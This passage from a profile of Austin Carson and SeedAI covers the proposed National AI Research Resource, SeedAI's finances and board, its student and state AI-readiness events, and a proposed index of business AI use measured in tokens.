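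By 2023, Carson wanted Congress to fund the NAIRR in full at the start, outside the yearly budget process, as it had for semiconductors. A year earlier, he had hoped to avoid a fight over billions of dollars. In the Quorum talk, he suggested that test beds funded through the CHIPS and Science Act could supply most of the computing, leaving only a smaller center to fund separately. He said the NAIRR was likely to match the economic and security benefits of the semiconductor money, dollar for dollar, but offered no calculation to support this.

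He also saw the NAIRR as an answer to the testing problem that had bothered him in 2022. It could give outside researchers controlled access to companies' models and let companies, agencies and universities share information in confidence. Some models might be too dangerous to release as open weights, the files that let anyone run and alter a model. The NAIRR could keep these models in a "semi-public environment," where researchers could study risks such as someone retraining a model to remove its safeguards.

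This is a sensible use of public computing, but the most important part depends on companies sharing their models, which Carson did not propose to require. In Las Vegas, it had taken the White House to get even limited access. Carson told the Quorum audience that some critics expected a large company to capture the NAIRR, or thought it would fund the wrong research. Spreading it over many sites, as he proposed, would make it harder for one supplier to control, though every site would still depend on a chip supplier.

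The National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 with 12 other federal agencies and 26 outside partners. That September, Wilson told the Senate that the full NAIRR still lacked funding and urged Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would authorize it.

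## Leading SeedAI from 2024 to 2026

Carson still runs SeedAI. Its page for an October 2026 meeting in Birmingham, Alabama, lists him as "Founder & CEO," and its latest tax return lists him as "President/CEO."

SeedAI reported seven employees for 2024. *AI-Ready America*, SeedAI's report on a January 2026 workshop in Washington, lists five organizers from SeedAI: Carson, Marina Meyjes, Joshua New, Anna Rulloda and Stuart Styron. New was the first author of a 2025 policy paper with Meyjes and Carson, and appeared with Carson on a podcast from the think tank CSIS, *Advancing AI Readiness with SeedAI's Austin Carson and Joshua New*. Styron handles inquiries from organizations that want to join SeedAI's local meetings. His title, director of strategic initiatives, comes only from ZoomInfo, a commercial database of business contacts.

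SeedAI now calls itself a nonprofit "focused on national AI readiness." It teaches people to use AI, runs educational programs for government staff and officials, and develops policy proposals.

### Money

The figures below come from SeedAI's tax returns, which Siviq's *Seedai Inc*, a page in a database of nonprofit filings, reproduces.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
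| 2021 | $87,380 | $14,717 | $72,663 |
| 2022 | $203,000 | $252,501 | $23,162 |
| 2023 | $1,486,325 | $1,881,027 | −$371,539 |
| 2024 | $2,586,716 | $2,338,182 | −$123,005 |

In 2023, the year it flew 220 people to Las Vegas, SeedAI spent $394,702 more than it took in, which pushed its net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) below zero. Carson lent it most of the difference. SeedAI owed $33,524 in total at the end of 2022 and owed Carson alone $405,283 a year later, so he must have lent it at least $371,000 during 2023.

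SeedAI still owed Carson $411,669 at the end of 2024, almost its entire debt, according to Siviq. The board had approved the loan under a written agreement. SeedAI recorded $20,386 in interest that year, about 5% of the balance, presumably on Carson's loan, since it had little other debt. The loan makes his remark about jumping off a gravy train look fairer. It also gives him a personal stake in SeedAI's fundraising, beyond his salary.

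That salary was $190,000 in 2024. He took no pay in 2021, and the whole payroll in 2023 was $124,827. SeedAI reported on its return that it did not follow the procedure in which independent people approve the chief executive's pay, using data on comparable salaries and keeping a record of the decision. This doesn't make the salary excessive, but the board has good reason to follow that procedure because SeedAI owes him $411,669.

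The public copies of the returns omit donors' names, as the law allows, but they show roughly how concentrated the giving was. For a charity like SeedAI, a private donor's gifts generally count as "public support" only up to 2% of the total. In 2021 SeedAI received $70,000 in contributions and reported $1,400 of public support, exactly 2%, so a single donor apparently gave all of it. Over the four years to 2024, $1.71 million out of $4.35 million was above the cap. Including the part of their gifts below the cap, large donors gave at least 41% of the money.

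SeedAI names two funders, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which both paid for the January 2026 workshop. NSF contributed $100,000. SeedAI reported no government grants for 2024, so the $2.6 million it received that year came from private donors, whom it has not had to identify.

### The board and its conflict rules

SeedAI began with a board of three: Carson, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as secretary, and Shane Tews as treasurer. Tews conducts interviews for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. By 2024, Tiffany Moore, Kellee Wicker and Tyrance Billingsley had joined the board. Clark's Anthropic and Billingsley's Black Tech Street both took part in the 2023 red-teaming event.

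SeedAI reported that it had a conflict-of-interest policy, monitored compliance, and required directors and officers to disclose their interests every year. Oddly, it explained that it enforces the policy by requiring all "employees, vendors, collaborators, and staff" to sign a nondisclosure agreement that includes language about conflicts. It did not mention directors in that explanation or say whether someone with a conflict must stay out of a decision. In its 2021 return, SeedAI said its governing documents, conflict policy and financial statements were available on request, but in its 2024 return it wrote "No documents available to the public."

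SeedAI counted five of its six directors as independent in 2024, all except Carson. For tax purposes, independence depends mostly on whether a director or a relative has received money from the organization, not on whether the director's employer has a stake in the policies the organization promotes. Clark therefore qualifies, even though SeedAI works on AI policy and he helped found Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies. The returns don't show whether Anthropic is also a donor.

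### What became of the 2023 plans

Hack the Future, the series of student events that grew out of AI Across America, continued for at least another year. Wilson told the Senate in September 2024 that SeedAI had held nine events and would hold a tenth in Houston on October 11. By then, SeedAI had held events in Tulsa and Cleveland, two of the four cities Carson had named in 2023. It had also held one in Atlanta and taken 47 students from three Houston colleges to SXSW.

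Wilson said the nine events had reached "over 250 students." That is hard to reconcile with his figures for the Las Vegas and SXSW groups, which total 267 people. Either he left Las Vegas out of the student total, or the other events were very small.

SeedAI has since taught students under other names. In August, probably of 2025, it helped run a half-day session in San Francisco for more than 100 middle and high school students, according to the Congressional App Challenge's *How Congress Taught Students to Build AI Apps in a Day*. Few of the students had programmed with AI before. They used AI tools to build prototype apps, including one for monitoring harmful algae, and Rep. Nancy Pelosi spent 45 minutes discussing their projects with them.

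The community college consortium became the National Applied Artificial Intelligence Consortium, and SeedAI gave the consortium's three founding colleges small grants in 2024. According to Wilson, SeedAI had by then given nine institutions a total of more than $90,000 in such grants. SeedAI's tax returns list only $37,500 in grants for all of 2024 and none for 2023. SeedAI may have booked the rest as event or program costs. Wilson also said that the grants were not a long-term solution and that SeedAI was shifting its effort to national consortia.

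The innovation lab probably never opened. In 2023 Carson described only "early discussions" about a lab to demonstrate the benefits of shared research computing, and at the end of 2024 SeedAI owned equipment worth $184. The closest thing to a successor is in Tulsa, where a technology hub won $51 million from the US Economic Development Administration. Wilson said SeedAI would work with Black Tech Street on one part of the hub's program, including getting high-performance computers. He did not say how much of the $51 million that part would receive.

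### The readiness workshop

The January 2026 workshop brought together about 100 people from government, business, education and charities. Its main conclusion was that the country already has the networks to spread AI skills. The Cooperative Extension System, through which universities advise farmers and rural residents, has had staff in nearly every county for over a century. The networks also include libraries, community colleges and more than 1,000 Small Business Development Centers. People trust these institutions, but the staff have neither the time nor the training to teach AI. SeedAI therefore recommended funding the staff first and the public second.

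It also advised starting with a local problem. New Mexico State University's AI institute, for example, asked cattle farmers what they needed before mentioning AI, and learned that they wanted to track their animals. Carson had made a similar point in 2022 about listening to communities.

SeedAI said it had tried not to rely on the people who always attend such meetings, but eleven participants worked for NSF, and many others came from federal departments and Washington think tanks.

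NSF launched a program the same year that closely matches the workshop's conclusions. NSF says the program, AI-Ready America, will set up a coordination hub in each state and territory, starting with ten states, at $1 million a year each for three years. A national coordinator will get up to $3 million a year. NSF lists SeedAI's report among the program's resources, but says the government's AI Action Plan informed the program. NSF paid for the workshop, sent eleven people to it, and was already using the name "AI-Ready America" in its description of the award. SeedAI may have helped shape the program, but NSF may equally have used the workshop to gather advice on a program it had already decided to launch.

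### AI Across America in 2026

SeedAI has also revived AI Across America, this time with state partners. The website has pages for Atlanta, Baton Rouge, Birmingham, Nashville, Oxford (probably the one in Mississippi) and Salt Lake City, none of which was a stop in the first series. SeedAI made first contact in Louisiana, according to Baton Rouge AI, a local group that had been building a network with Louisiana State University.

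SeedAI scheduled the Birmingham meeting for October 14, 2026, at Innovation Depot, a center for startups. Its partners were the University of Alabama and its Birmingham campus, a teaching center at Auburn University, the state's economic development partnership, Innovation Depot, and AI groups from Huntsville and Birmingham. The agenda had five panels of 45 minutes each:

- Turning research funding into economic and scientific benefits.
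- Using AI to speed up research, with Carson as moderator.
- AI governance, with two state legislators and Alabama's chief AI officer.
- Computing infrastructure, and what communities get from new data centers.
- Attracting AI companies and keeping them in the state.

These are practical questions, and the speakers could act on the answers. But the panel on data centers consisted of two university computing managers, a vice president of Alabama Power and the head of a chamber of commerce, with the president of the economic development partnership as moderator. Nobody on the panel represented residents who might object to a data center or worry about their electricity bills.

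The agenda also does not specify what each partner would contribute, although partner contributions were central to Carson's original model. The partners may have made commitments privately. The Birmingham conference appears well chosen, but SeedAI set no public target by which to judge it.

### His views in 2025 and 2026

Carson has argued that the United States will keep its lead in AI by making AI useful and letting more people help build it. *The Path to Enduring AI Leadership*, an undated podcast page from the data center builder Compass Datacenters, quotes him as saying that even the most advanced AI will "unquestionably fail" if it doesn't meet real needs. The page's heading, "Winning the AI Race Doesn't Mean Beating China," is the company's wording. Carson himself says that "the brilliance of the American people" will allow the country "to win internationally." He differs from more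 hawkish people mainly on how the country should win.

In March 2026, Carson discussed the foundations of AI policy on a Lawfare podcast with Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The summary of Frazier, Watney and Carson (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, describes research funding, public computing, immigration and congressional expertise as "boring" subjects that may matter more than "headline-grabbing rules." It attributes the argument to both guests, so the emphasis on immigration, for instance, may be Watney's. Carson has long been concerned with expertise in Congress, and others share the concern. An expert quoted in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* said that the American system leaves Congress to write the laws, though its members and staff are seldom at the leading edge of science or technology.

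His most detailed recent proposal is also about what the government knows. New, Meyjes and Carson (2025), in *The U.S. Needs A Generative AI Intensity Index*, argued that officials can't tell which industries AI is really changing. The Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, but a firm whose employees occasionally consult ChatGPT gives the same "yes" as a law firm that has rebuilt its work around it. The proposed index would work as follows:

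1. AI companies already count the tokens, or small pieces of text and other data, that each customer's use consumes, because they bill by them.
2. The index would convert these counts into a common unit, so that different models and media were comparable.
3. It would link each business customer to its official industry code and publish totals by industry.
4. The companies would run a pilot. A federal task force would then work out how to add the index to official statistics.

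The idea is clever because the data already exist and, by the paper's estimate, four providers account for about 86% of business use. Its weakness is that tokens measure computing, not economic value. As tokens get cheaper, a firm may use ten times as many for the same work. The paper acknowledged this "token inflation" and suggested adjusting for it, but did not say how. The index would also miss models that firms run on their own machines, and it depends on companies volunteering their data. The paper called usage data from AI companies the "most promising" existing approach and used Anthropic's Economic Index as its leading example. That assessment may well be right, but Clark's seat on SeedAI's board is a reason to want a second opinion.

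### The case for rules first

People who want binding safety rules first can make a strong case from Carson's experience. Institutions take years to build, as the long wait for the National AI Research Resource showed, while AI companies release new models every few months. Expertise also has limited use without legal power. In 2023 the companies decided how far the public could test their models, and better-informed congressional staff would not have changed that. A campaign to get every school and small business using AI also makes more people dependent on systems that no one has had to prove safe.

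The Economic Policy Institute and allied groups made this argument about the workplace to Congress in 2026. Forty organizations warned that without "appropriate guardrails," employers' use of AI could expose workers to discrimination and threaten their rights and privacy. The Future of Life Institute, best known for warning about catastrophic risks from AI, signed later.

Carson is open to regulation. In his 2023 comments, he expected independent auditors to do much of the work of understanding advanced AI. He proposed a new national advisory body to help them and to connect research with regulation, so that rules would be practical and based on evidence. His order of priorities is reasonable for ordinary uses of AI, where mistakes are usually reversible, but much less so for the most capable models. If one of those models could cause a catastrophe, the government would need the power to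 stop its release, even if the institutions to study it were still being built.

Carson's position on federal preemption, in which Congress would override state AI laws, is unclear from SeedAI's events. SeedAI has treated states as legitimate regulators at these events. The Birmingham meeting had a panel on state governance, and the Wilson Center's *The Power of State and Local* advertised a joint event with SeedAI on the "leadership" of states and cities in the growth and governance of AI. But someone could organize both and still favor a single federal standard.

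### From underrepresented communities to AI readiness

SeedAI's description of its purpose has changed a good deal. In its first tax return, it promised "a more diverse AI workforce." SXSW's *Inkling obo SeedAI* described its 2023 goal as to "address inequity in access to technology, funding, and education," and Carson's Senate comments that year referred repeatedly to underrepresented communities. In September 2024, Wilson still spoke of "engaging diverse communities." The mission statement in the tax return Carson signed in June 2025 refers instead to "fostering community engagement." By 2026, SeedAI described its purpose as "AI readiness" for all Americans.

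The timing suggests a political reason, since the Trump administration began dismantling federal diversity programs in January 2025 and SeedAI was working with federal money a year later. But "readiness" also suits an organization that has moved from running student events to working on state economies, and Carson has always tried to appeal to both parties.

Under the new name, SeedAI still organizes local meetings, works with community colleges and teaches government staff. The Birmingham agenda included a speaker from Alabama A&M, a historically Black university. The workshop report warned that without deliberate planning, the benefits of AI would go to people who were already well placed.

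The larger change is that SeedAI now mostly helps people adopt AI, whereas in 2023 it was recruiting them to test models and help judge whether AI was good enough. The four sessions of the 2026 workshop covered local coordination, national efforts, strategies for particular industries, and AI literacy, and none was about testing.
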